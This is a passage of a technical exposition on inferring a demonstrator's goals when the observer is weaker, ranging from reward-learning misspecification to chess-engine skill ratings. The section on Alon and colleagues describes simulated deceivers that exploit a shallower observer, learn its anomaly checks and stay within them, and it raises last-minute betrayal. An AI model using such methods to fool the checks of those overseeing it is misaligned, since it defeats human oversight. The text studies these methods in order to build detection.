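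An observer may also look too early. Just after a chess sacrifice, the player seems to have thrown away a piece. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has been too busy to clean his room, so his ideal room can't be inferred from the mess. Most human projects, unlike chess games, have no clear end. When Shah and colleagues ran RLSP with fewer steps than Alice had really taken, its inferences about what she wanted became uncertain. When they ran it with many more steps, it still learned what to avoid but no longer inferred that she wanted the apples, because someone who picks only two in 100 steps can't care much about them.

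Finally, the observer must be able to recognise the outcome. A spectator who doesn't know what checkmate is may see a game stop with most of the pieces still on the board and conclude that the player was trying to avoid captures. Programs that learn their own features have the same difficulty. The doors in the vase room are just squares, and nothing marks them out for such a program, so Lindner and colleagues had to supply those features by hand. In the simulated part of *The Imitator Game*, switching video encoders lowered one type of robot controller's success rate on familiar tasks from 67 to 14 per cent, but lowered another's only from 81 to 72 per cent.

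### How competent the demonstrator must be

Unlike inverse transition learning, reading a goal from outcomes doesn't require every action to be close to optimal, because a player can make several poor moves and still win. The observer does need a good estimate of how often someone with each goal would bring about the outcome, which requires knowing roughly how skilled the demonstrator is.

This matters much more for failures than for successes. If the chess player is certainly strong, failing to win is good evidence that it wanted to lose, with odds of 0.99 / 0.05, or about 20 to 1. If there is instead an even chance that the player is a beginner, who wins only 20 per cent of games when trying to, the probability of failing despite wanting to win rises to 0.425, and the odds fall to 2.3 to 1. A win remains strong evidence of wanting to win, at 57 to 1, because players who are trying to lose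 hardly ever win, whatever their skill.

The observer can therefore learn a lot from a difficult result even if it knows little about the demonstrator, but it needs good evidence of competence before it infers anything from a result that didn't happen. The demonstrator must also have had the opportunity to bring the result about. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air but didn't put it there, so RLSP would not discover this preference. Similarly, Bob may be capable of cleaning his room, but its state reveals little about what he wants until he has had time to clean it.

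## The view that a weaker observer should detect misfit and report a range of goals

An observer may have no good estimate of what a far more capable demonstrator would do, or even achieve, under each goal. A more cautious view is that the observer should check whether any of its models fits and report every goal the evidence allows, rather than only the one that fits best.

### Why a shallow reasoner cannot model a deeper one

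Research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, offers one argument that some demonstrators lie outside an observer's models. Researchers rank agents by depth of mentalising, which counts the layers in thoughts such as "she thinks that I think". An agent at depth −1 treats other people's actions as part of the environment. An agent at depth 0 assumes that others are at depth −1 and infers their goals from what they do. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) points out that this inference is Bayesian IRL. An agent at depth 1 models others as depth-0 observers, so it can predict what they will conclude from its behaviour.

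Suppose Ann, at depth 0, tries to model Ben, at depth 1. Ben's plans depend on his model of Ann, so her model of Ben would have to include a model of herself, which would include her model of Ben, and so on. The hierarchy avoids this regress by letting each agent model only agents shallower than itself. Thinking harder at the same depth doesn't help Ann, because the true explanation of Ben's behaviour is not among her hypotheses.

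This limit follows from how the hierarchy defines depth, and it doesn't show that a real person is stuck at one level. Ann could move to depth 2 and model Ben correctly, but then someone at depth 3 could take advantage of her.

### A sender who pretends to be random

Alon and colleagues simulated an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, from nothing to everything in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver is at depth 0 and considers three kinds of sender. One makes random offers, and the other two are selfish and want to keep at least 0.1 or at least 0.5 of each unit. Refusing low offers makes a selfish sender raise them but has no effect on a random one, so a receiver who thinks the sender is random should accept everything.

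A selfish sender at depth 1 exploits this by opening with a fairly generous offer. With the settings Alon and colleagues used, a selfish depth −1 sender opens with an offer of 0.5 about 0.4 per cent of the time and a random sender does so 9 per cent of the time, so this offer multiplies the receiver's odds that the sender is random by about 21. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, the sender kept 40 per cent more than the receiver expected when its minimum was 0.1, and 70 per cent more when it was 0.5.

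The receiver applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout. But Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, so it can give "random" a high probability even when "random" describes the offers poorly.

### Checking whether any model fits

Alon and colleagues therefore add two checks, which the receiver applies to every kind of sender it can imagine. One concerns behaviour. For each action a, the receiver compares its observed frequency F̂(a) with the frequency F(a) that this kind of sender would produce, and requires

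|F̂(a) − F(a)| ≤ δ × F(a)

A random sender should make each of the 11 offers one time in 11. If the sender offers 0.1 in six of 12 rounds, the observed frequency is 0.5, and the difference is 4.5 times the expected frequency. The receiver then rules out "random" if the tolerance δ is below 4.5. After a single round the difference is already 10 times the expected frequency, so δ has to start large and shrink as the game goes on.

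This version assumes that each action is independent of earlier ones, but a selfish sender responds to refusals. For such cases, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers from each kind of sender and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more. If the real sequence shrinks by an unusual amount compared with the simulated ones, that kind of sender fails the check.

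The other check simulates the receiver's total earnings with each kind of sender and requires its real total to fall between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. A receiver who accepts every offer from a random sender expects 6 units over 12 rounds, and with ω = 0.1 the limits are about 4.6 and 7.4. A sender whose offers average 0.2 would fail this check because the receiver would earn only 2.4 units.

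The receiver permanently rules out any kind of sender that fails either check. If no kinds are left, it stops relying on its inferences and follows an "out-of-belief" policy. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every remaining offer, which hurts both players. A depth-1 sender can predict this response, so the threat alone changes its behaviour. With the checks in place, deceptive senders still posed as random senders, but they had to vary their offers and pay more. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

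The other test was a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Two payoff tables list what the column player pays the row player, and one of them applies for all 12 rounds. The row player may know which one, but the column player doesn't, and neither sees any payoffs until the end.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
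| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A depth −1 row player expects the column player to choose at random, so it plays top under Table 1, where top averages 2 points and bottom 0.67. A depth-0 column player who sees top infers Table 1 and plays middle, losing nothing. A depth-1 row player under Table 1 can play bottom instead. The column player then infers Table 2, plays left, and loses 4 points. This deception gave the row player an average advantage of 7 points.

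A depth-2 column player recognizes the bluff and chooses right, which wins 2 points a round. The depth-1 row player is now the weaker reasoner. Without the checks, it attributes its opponent's strange choices to noise. With them, it notices that no depth-0 opponent would play this way and switches to top, the action with the best worst case. The column player's best reply is middle, and both players get 0. The row player has protected itself without working out what its opponent was doing, but has given up any chance of winning.

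### What false alarms cost

Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of δ and ω in the ultimatum game. Strict settings often flagged senders who were in fact random, and the receiver then lost money by refusing their offers. These errors follow from the definition of ω. At ω = 0.3, the value that produced the 40 per cent reduction, about 60 per cent of random senders would finish outside the earnings limits for their own kind. Even more would fall outside them at some point during the game, and a single failure is permanent.

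Strict checks can also hurt a receiver who faces a real deceiver. Against the sender with a minimum of 0.1, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with playing without checks. A fairer split of the money therefore does not always leave the weaker player better off. No single setting worked best against every sender.

Vigilance can have other drawbacks. In *Between prudence and paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated agents that reason too deeply about others, and found that these agents become paranoid and lose both trust and reward.

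A receiver would raise an alarm if its expectations about ordinary senders were wrong or if its sender were unexpectedly generous, so an alarm alone doesn't identify its cause. This matters for someone watching an expert, because an expert who acts strangely usually isn't trying to cheat anyone. Refusing to cooperate would be the wrong response to a surgeon's unfamiliar technique, for example. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, and roboticists had already built something similar.

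### A robot that lowers its confidence

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that learns how a person wants it to carry a cup. They extended the idea of model confidence that Fisac and colleagues had used for people walking near a robot. The arm considers three features of a movement x: its speed, the cup's distance from the table, and its closeness to a laptop. A goal is a set of weights θ on the feature totals Φ(x), which count as costs, and the robot assumes

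P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × θ · Φ(x))

The robot infers θ and β together, with the length of θ fixed at 1 because a low β would otherwise look the same as small weights. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot concludes that none of its goals explains what the person did.

In one example, the demonstration kept the cup as close to the table as possible. The robot put most of its probability on the right weights and the highest β. When a real person demonstrated the same goal less precisely, the robot still found the right weights, but with a lower β. In another example, the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a feature missing from the robot's model. The robot spread its probability almost evenly over all the goals, at the lowest values of β.

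When β is near 0, the demonstration barely changes the robot's beliefs about the goal. The robot can then ask the person what they meant or carry on with its original task.

The same idea works when a person pushes the arm in the middle of a task, but the robot then needs an answer almost immediately. It compares the person's push, u, with the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the features by the same amount:

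β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of joints the person can push and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and the squared size of the push is 10. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, β is 3.5, and the robot can treat the push as an efficient attempt to change a feature in its model. If a squared size of 2 would have been enough, β is only 0.44, and the person was probably trying to change something else. In one test, a person kept turning the cup upright, but the robot's model included only distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly inferred a preference about that distance, and its path began to oscillate. When it estimated β instead, it mostly ignored the pushes and moved smoothly.

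Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing goal for slight noise, especially when it has many goals to choose from. Each input may then fit some goal, so the robot needs many inputs before no single goal fits them all. At the closed bridge, for example, an observer who suspects that the walker likes scenery would give ten river walks in a row a probability of 28 per cent, which is too high to indicate a misfit.

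If the observer knows β, a check on typical behaviour could eventually reveal the misfit, because even a walker who loves scenery has less than a 5 per cent chance of taking 24 walks without a crossing. But if the reward is flexible enough, no check on fit will reveal a problem.

### Acting on a set of goals

Even when a model fits, it usually fits with many goals, because of shaping and the other sources of ambiguity in rewards. Most algorithms pick one of these more or less arbitrarily. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set, which they call the feasible set, and choosing the action or policy x whose worst loss is smallest:

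minimise over x: max L(R, x) over every R in the feasible set

L(R, x) is the loss from choosing x if R is the true reward. The smallest worst-case loss that any x can achieve measures how uninformative the evidence is for the task.

Suppose a person values a 50/50 gamble between A and B at 0. The rewards could be +M for A and −M for B, where M is anything from −10 to 10. An assistant must choose for this person between the same gamble with a 0.6 probability of A and a safe alternative worth 1. The gamble is now worth 0.2M, which could be anything from −2 to 2.

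| Choice | Loss if M = 10 | Loss if M = −10 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always gamble | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gamble a quarter of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An assistant that happened to pick M = 10 from the set would gamble and risk losing 3, while the robust policy risks only 0.75. But if M could be as large as 1,000 in either direction, even the best policy could lose about 100, which is far too much when the safe alternative is worth 1. The assistant should then say that it doesn't know enough to choose.

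If an observer has to name a single reward, the most robust choice may be one that the evidence rules out. Suppose the evidence leaves only M = 10 and M = −10. The reward with the smallest worst-case distance from the truth is then M = 0.

All of this assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set, and the observer needs a transition function and a planner to compute that set. In the earlier example, the gamble reached A with probability 0.6 but the observer believed the odds were even, so it would keep only pairs of rewards that average 2. That excludes the true pair, +10 and −10, so the worst-case guarantee no longer holds.

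The observer could instead keep every reward that fits under any probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6. This set would include the true pair, but also many more wrong ones. Lazzati and Metelli's framework can similarly allow for an imperfect expert by keeping every reward under which the expert's return is within some tolerance t of the best possible. This helps a shallow observer only if t is large enough to cover the observer's own errors in calculating the best return.

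### Bounds on what an agent will do

An observer may know the goal but not the world model, as with the medical AI whose two possible models recommend different treatments. Bellot and colleagues work out how much the observer can still predict. They assume the AI is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about each treatment's effects in the recorded setting match the records. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will prefer after another drug sets every patient's blood pressure to the same value, z.

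Patients who already had blood pressure z respond as the records show. The records don't reveal how the others would respond at z, so the AI might believe that a treatment would cure all of them or none. The AI's estimate of how much better treatment d is than treatment d* must therefore be at least

P_d(z, success) + P_d*(z, failure) − 1

where P_d(z, success) is the share of patients given d who had blood pressure z and recovered. If this number is positive, the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose d*. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, so if no comparison between treatments gives a positive number, the AI could have a world model that makes any of them the best.

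Suppose 90 per cent of patients had blood pressure z, and d worked for 90 per cent of them while d* worked for 30 per cent. The bound is 0.81 + 0.63 − 1 = 0.44, so the observer can rule out d*. If only 40 per cent of patients had that blood pressure, the bound is 0.36 + 0.28 − 1 = −0.36, and the observer can't rule out either treatment. If at most half of the patients had it, the bound is never positive, however different the treatments are.

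The share was 40 per cent in the medical AI's records. The table gives the bounds that Bellot and colleagues calculate under several assumptions. The worst possible value is −1.

| What the observer assumes | Second treatment over first | First treatment over second |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the records | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs are within 0.1 of the records | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
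| The new patients are older, and 90% have high blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

Every number is negative, so the observer can't exclude either treatment in any of these cases. When the change is unspecified, the observer can't exclude either one whatever the records contain. Records from several settings tighten the bounds, as does knowing which hidden causes could affect both blood pressure and recovery.

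Even in a familiar setting, an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal all of its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes its decisions would have turned out equally well for the same person in a different group, such as another gender. When outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, the range of possible answers always has a width of 1, so behaviour alone can never show that the AI believes its decisions are close to fair.

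These bounds can also test fit. If an agent takes an action that they exclude, it has a different goal, has different beliefs about the recorded setting, or chose badly. But the observer needs results for every action, including those the agent avoids, so the test can't help with the traveller's bridge.

### Whether caution wastes evidence

Suppose a person keeps pushing a robot to turn its coffee cup upright, but the robot's model has no feature for the cup's angle. The person clearly cares about something, and a robot that ignores the pushes will keep spilling coffee. A critic could therefore object that an observer who abstains throws away information. This is a good objection to dismissing unexplained behaviour but a weaker one to lowering confidence, because the robot can still ask what the person wants, or store the pushes and reinterpret them once someone adds the missing feature.

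Choosing for the worst case also discards evidence, because it gives an unlikely goal as much influence as a likely one. In the gamble, suppose the assistant has good reason to think M is 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Gambling is then worth 1.6 on average, while gambling a quarter of the time is worth only 1.15. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume nobody has such probabilities. An observer with probabilities it has reason to trust should use them, but a weaker observer often lacks that reason because its probabilities come from the same faulty model it is trying to check.

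The objection that a stronger agent can learn the checks and stay within them is harder to answer. Alon and colleagues assume that it will. Their deceptive sender simulates the receiver, works out what the checks would detect, and devises a new deception that passes. They compare this to Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. They reply that having to pass the checks limits how much the sender can gain. With ω = 0.1, a sender that poses as random must leave the receiver at least about 4.6 of the expected 6 units by the end, so it can take only about 1.4 units more than a random sender would.

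This reply is convincing when the observer can measure what it cares about and the harm builds up gradually. It fails if the agent can behave well for a long time and then do serious damage in one step. Alon and colleagues say their framework should also account for last-minute betrayal.

An honest expert may also pass the checks without trying to. In an easy endgame, a chess champion makes much the same moves as a competent amateur, so a spectator's model of an amateur fits the champion's moves well. That fit is no reason to trust the model when the champion reaches a difficult position.

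## Whether a small error in the model stays small in the inferred goal

No observer has a perfect model of the agent it watches, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct goal. Skalse and Abate prove that it may not, even when the observer has the right transition function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it does under certain conditions, and their experiments support this. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of error and allow different goals.

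### The distance between two goals

Skalse and Abate compute their distance between goals, which runs from 0 to 1, in three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from a given reward only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, find the smallest. (The size of a reward is the square root of the sum of its squared values.)
2. Divide that reward by its size, so that its new size is 1.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

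Suppose the road is worth 3 to the woman leaving home and the lane is worth 1. Adding the same amount to both wouldn't change her choice, so step 1 subtracts 2 from each, which leaves +1 and −1. Step 2 turns these into +0.71 and −0.71. For someone who prefers the lane, the signs are reversed, and the distance between the two people is 1. But the distance between the woman and someone who prefers the road by only 0.01 is 0, because step 2 removes information about how strong a preference is.

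*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* justifies this choice of distance on the grounds that any other distance that gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from pursuing the wrong goal can differ from it only by constant factors. The loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, so a person who barely cares which policy is followed can suffer a total loss on this measure while losing almost nothing in absolute terms.

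### Opposite goals with nearly the same behaviour

Suppose the demonstrator's policy never differs from the observer's prediction by more than δ, whatever the goal. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred goal is then guaranteed to be within ε of the true one if and only if any two goals more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. Otherwise, a slight error could lead the observer to confuse two very different goals.

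They then prove that no continuous behavioural model passes this test, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy, as in the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models.

With β = 1, a woman who prefers the road by 0.01 takes it on 50.25 per cent of mornings, and one who prefers the lane by 0.01 takes the road on 49.75 per cent. Their behaviour differs by only half a percentage point, but their goals are at the maximum distance of 1. Weaker preferences can make the difference in behaviour arbitrarily small. Even if the model is right, a limited sample causes the same confusion between the two goals. The neighbour would need about 160,000 mornings before he could expect the share spent on the road to lie two standard errors from one half.

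Skalse and Abate remark that their proof shows a small model error causing a large error in the inferred goal only when rewards are close to zero, where the agent is almost indifferent. They expect such goals to be rare and a learning algorithm to be unlikely to propose them. Their theorems about a wrong transition function apply to every true goal, since a very different goal always exists that produces the same behaviour.

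Skalse and Abate prove that requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help. Potential shaping, such as the bonus and charge at the bakery, can make the reward large while the woman remains almost indifferent. To help, a minimum would have to apply after step 1, which removes the shaping.

Very strong preferences can also make people with different goals behave almost identically. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to one person, and 10, 0 and 5 to another. With β = 1, both take the first route more than 99 per cent of the time, and no route's probability differs between them by more than 0.7 percentage points. Their goals are 0.5 apart, though, and if the first route closes, they will almost always take different routes. With a strong expert, this problem is more likely than the near-indifference in the proof, because experts rarely choose almost at random.

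If the size of the reward after step 1 must lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, a Boltzmann-rational observer with the right parameters has a guarantee that for every ε there is some δ such that a model error below δ keeps the error in the inferred goal below ε. This holds because only equivalent goals produce the same policy and the limits exclude arbitrarily small and large rewards. How small δ must be depends on the task.

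### A condition that keeps the error in proportion

Hong and colleagues describe a goal by a short list of numbers, θ. The observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the demonstrator's actions, of

log(true probability of the action / probability under the model)

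It is 0 when the model is exactly right. Like Skalse and Abate, they prove that a small error can have a large effect. In their example, a demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers earn more if θ is near 0, and high numbers if θ is near 1. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, as the observer assumes, except when θ is below 0.001. In that case, it overrates a tiny interval at one number and is about a billion times as likely to choose from that interval as the model predicts.

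If the interval is a trillionth wide, the demonstrator still chooses from it less than once in 1,000 times, so the model is nearly right. But if the interval is at 1 and the only recorded choice falls inside it, the observer infers that θ is near 1 when it is near 0. Hong and colleagues prove that such a demonstrator exists for any recorded data and any permitted model error, as long as actions are continuous. They consider the case unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions, and the demonstrator would hardly ever take those actions or any close to them.

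Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. For every action, the graph of its log-probability against θ must curve downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

(2 / c) × the model's error

With plenty of data, the observer's model at the true θ fits the behaviour worse than a perfect model would, by exactly the model's error. No other θ can improve the fit by more than that. Because of the curvature, if the true θ is at distance x from the best-fitting one, it fits worse by at least cx²/2, so cx²/2 can't exceed the model's error.

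Let θ be how much the woman prefers the road, and suppose the observer knows that it is between −2 and 2. With β = 1, c is about 0.105. If θ is 2, the model predicts that she takes the road on 88 per cent of mornings, but out of habit she takes it on only 85 per cent. The model's error is 0.0042, so by the bound, the error in θ is at most 0.28. The observer infers that θ is 1.73, an error of 0.27.

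The guarantee is much weaker for a near-perfect expert, whose log-probabilities hardly curve. If θ can be as large as 10, c falls to 0.000045. Under the model, an expert with θ = 10 takes the worse option once in 22,000 choices. If the expert actually does so once in 1,000, the model's error is 0.002, half that for the woman, but the observer infers 6.9 instead of 10.

Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where one move is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the move's probability has two peaks as θ varies. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could make a disastrous inference without knowing it.

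They also bound the model's error when the demonstrator and observer have different transition functions. With d as the distance that Viano and colleagues use, the model's error is at most

2 × (number of actions) × Rmax × d / (1 − γ)²

For two actions, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the bound is 400d. To guarantee an error as small as the woman's, d would have to be about 0.00001. The error disappears as d approaches 0, but the bound guarantees little at realistic values of d. A similar bound holds for a wrong discount factor.

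### Tests with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested in simulation whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred goal. On three 8-by-4 grids, a demonstrator could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and had to avoid lava. Moves went in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated that risk and so favoured the distant goal, while others discounted the future too heavily and favoured the waypoint. The observer assumed near-optimal behaviour and chose among 64 possible values for the distant goal. The error in the inferred value grew with the model's error, but less than proportionally.

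The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position from 10,000 recorded observations. One set of demonstrators misjudged the engines' power, and another had not finished training.

They then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer began with a model of a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation of the real players. The inferred position became more accurate as the share of human behaviour rose, and no small model error produced a terrible result.

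This is encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. The unknown goal was always a single number, and the researchers improved the observer's model by mixing in the correct answer. A real observer has to find a better model by itself, and may change its model in ways that fit the data without bringing it closer to the truth.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured what happens when the observer misses a bias altogether. They simulated biased demonstrators by changing one part of the Q equation at a time. For example, an optimist exaggerated the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted planner applied the equation only a few times. The main test used 20 random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards.

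An observer that treated these demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. Using the wrong model also increased the observer's error by much more than the error varied between biases when the observer modelled each one correctly. In a grid example, a planner that looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. The observer assumes the planner saw both and concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

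A roughly correct model often removed much of this loss. In many cases, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. So did an observer that knew the demonstrator was short-sighted but confused a low discount factor with a limit on planning steps. This fits the results of Hong and colleagues, since getting only the strength of a bias wrong is a smaller model error than omitting a strong bias.

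### Why the positive and negative results are compatible

The two groups can disagree about how large the same mistake is. If the woman's true preference for the road is 0.01 and the observer infers −0.01, Hong and colleagues' squared error is 0.0004, while Skalse and Abate's distance is the largest possible. If the true value is 2 and the observer infers 20, the squared error is 324, but the distance is 0.

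Skalse and Abate's and Hong and colleagues' results on transition functions appear to conflict because they cover different classes of rewards. As the observer's transition function approaches the true one, Skalse and Abate's guarantee stays at 0.5 or worse, while Hong and colleagues' error shrinks to zero. In the 50/50 gamble between +M and −M, the value of M doesn't affect behaviour, so the log-probability doesn't change with M, which makes c zero and the bound infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only one θ fits best.

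*Quantifying the Sensitivity* objects that this assumption fails in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. The objection is fair for flexible rewards, but much weaker when a designer has good reason to think a goal depends on one or two known quantities.

| Result | Measure of error | Cases | Rewards allowed | Small error guaranteed? |
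|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate, slightly wrong policy | How goals rank policies | Worst, near indifference | Any | No |
| Skalse and Abate, wrong transition function | How goals rank policies | Worst, but for every true goal | Any | No |
| Hong and colleagues, contrived bias | Distance in θ | Worst | Described by θ | No |
| Hong and colleagues, log-concave models | Distance in θ | Average over data sets | Described by θ, with one best fit | Yes |
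| Viano and colleagues | Return in the learner's world | Worst, if the learner can match the expert | Depend only on the state | Yes |

### Copying a skill and learning a goal

Someone who wants a robot to copy a skill needs it to perform well in its own world. The perturbation theorem is little cause for concern here, because reversing a preference of 0.01 loses at most 0.01 per choice. The designer can also restrict the reward to a few features. The results that matter most are Viano and colleagues' bound and typical performance in tests.

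Learning what an agent wants also requires a goal that holds in new situations and a class of rewards rich enough to contain it. Hong and colleagues don't try to bound performance in an unknown environment, because some environments would greatly amplify a small error in the reward. The theorems on wrong transition functions are the most relevant to learning a goal that holds in new situations.

A guarantee that covers only likely goals may still be enough if the observer knows which goals are likely. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true goal belongs to a restricted class with probability 0.95, and the observer always chooses from that class when it can, then any guarantee for the class holds with probability at least 0.95. The observer needs evidence for that probability from a source other than its own doubtful model.

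A driving simulation by Chan and colleagues shows how far the two aims can diverge. A driver wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The observer knew how many steps ahead the driver planned. One method compared four possible goals, and a score of 1.386 meant it had learned nothing. Another estimated the reward weights directly. A similarity of 1 meant the estimated weights pointed in the right direction, and a return of 1 matched the best possible driving.

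| Steps the driver planned | Score on four goals (lower is better) | Similarity of weights | Return from estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With the seven-step driver, the estimated weights were about 70 degrees from the true ones but still earned 86 per cent of the best return. That return might be good enough for an engineer, but the weights are a poor guide to how much the driver values speed. The deepest planner's behaviour was also the least informative about its goal, because it merged in much the same way under all four goals, while the shorter-sighted drivers left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed. The comparison is small, and the second method began its search at the true weights, which should have made its task easier.

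### A test for a weaker observer

In the tests by Hong and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, the demonstrator, rather than the observer, usually had the faulty beliefs or short horizon. To test whether small errors stay small when the observer is weaker, researchers would need a demonstrator that plans well, knows its world and has a known reward. They would give the observer a worse world model or a shallower planner, then improve it in small steps until it matched the demonstrator's. At each step they would measure Skalse and Abate's distance between the true and inferred goals, and performance in the original world and in several changed ones. They would repeat the test with rewards based on a few features and with a separate reward for every transition.

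If the distance fell steadily with both kinds of reward, Hong and colleagues' optimism would also apply to weaker observers. If it fell only with the simple rewards, success would depend on knowing in advance what kind of goal to look for. As planning depth increased, the distance might stay high and then drop suddenly, as the shallow observer's error did in the sacrifice example.

Earlier experiments cover only parts of this test. Viano and colleagues varied the dynamics, and Xu and colleagues and MacGlashan and Littman varied the observer's planning depth, but all judged the result by performance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured belief in the true goal, but only among a short list of goals and without narrowing the gap between observer and demonstrator step by step. These experiments therefore do not show how quickly a weaker observer's estimate of the goal improves as its model improves.

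## Whether a weaker planner can judge a stronger one

An observer who trusts a demonstrator's choices over its own world model, or who infers a goal from what the demonstrator achieves, needs to estimate the demonstrator's competence. If the demonstrator plans further ahead, the observer can't do this by working through the moves. Chess is the clearest test of whether the observer can judge competence anyway, because both players want to win and Elo ratings measure their strength from results alone. A player rated 180 points above an opponent is expected to score about 74 per cent of the points.

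### Champions scored by a weaker program

In 2006, Guid and Bratko, in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, used a chess program called Crafty to compare fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. Crafty's rating was about 2620, lower than those of many of the champions. In each position it searched 12 plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player, and valued the possible moves in pawns. A champion's score was the average of

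|value of Crafty's best move − value of the move played|

so a lower score is better. The researchers took 1,397 games from title matches, with more than 37,000 positions. They skipped the first 11 moves, where modern opening theory would have favoured recent champions, and any position that Crafty's values marked as already won or lost.

A player who avoids complications has fewer chances to go wrong, so Guid and Bratko also measured how complex the positions were. Whenever Crafty's top-ranked move changed as it searched deeper, they added the gap in value between its best and second-best moves to the position's complexity score. They then estimated how much each champion would have lost per move in positions of average complexity. The table shows eight of the fourteen champions.

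| Champion | Average loss per move | Complexity of positions | Expected loss at average complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.28 | 0.111 |
| Kramnik | 0.106 | 0.32 | 0.105 |
| Karpov | 0.128 | 0.31 | 0.129 |
| Kasparov | 0.129 | 0.32 | 0.130 |
| Fischer | 0.138 | 0.38 | 0.137 |
| Tal | 0.149 | 0.40 | 0.146 |
| Euwe | 0.178 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Steinitz | 0.230 | 0.41 | 0.222 |

José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest loss but also the simplest positions, and Kramnik ranks above him when both face the same complexity. Max Euwe and Steinitz rank last with or without this adjustment for complexity.

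To check Crafty's reliability, the researchers compared the difference between two opponents' average losses with the result of their game, and found a rank correlation of 0.89. If White's moves lose more than Black's by Crafty's values, White ends up in a position that Crafty rates as worse. The correlation therefore mainly shows that Crafty can identify the winning side once the game is nearly decided, not that it values each move correctly.

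Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) provide better support by repeating the scoring with Crafty searching to every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz kept the same rank at every depth. Across 100 random samples of 500 positions each, Capablanca had the best score in 95 per cent of sample-depth combinations. Even a very shallow planner was good enough for this purpose, whereas the shallow observer of the sacrifice stayed wrong until it planned far enough ahead to reach the payoff.

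*Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2011) reported the same order for those three players with three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. Chess programs often disagree about a single position. Ten programs searching 12 plies gave values from 0.20 to −0.35 for one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca. Averaged over thousands of positions, such disagreements had little effect on the ranking of players whose scores were far apart, but they mattered more when scores were close. Rybka 3 put Kasparov ahead of Karpov, reversing Crafty's order, and rated Bobby Fischer's play much more highly than Crafty had.

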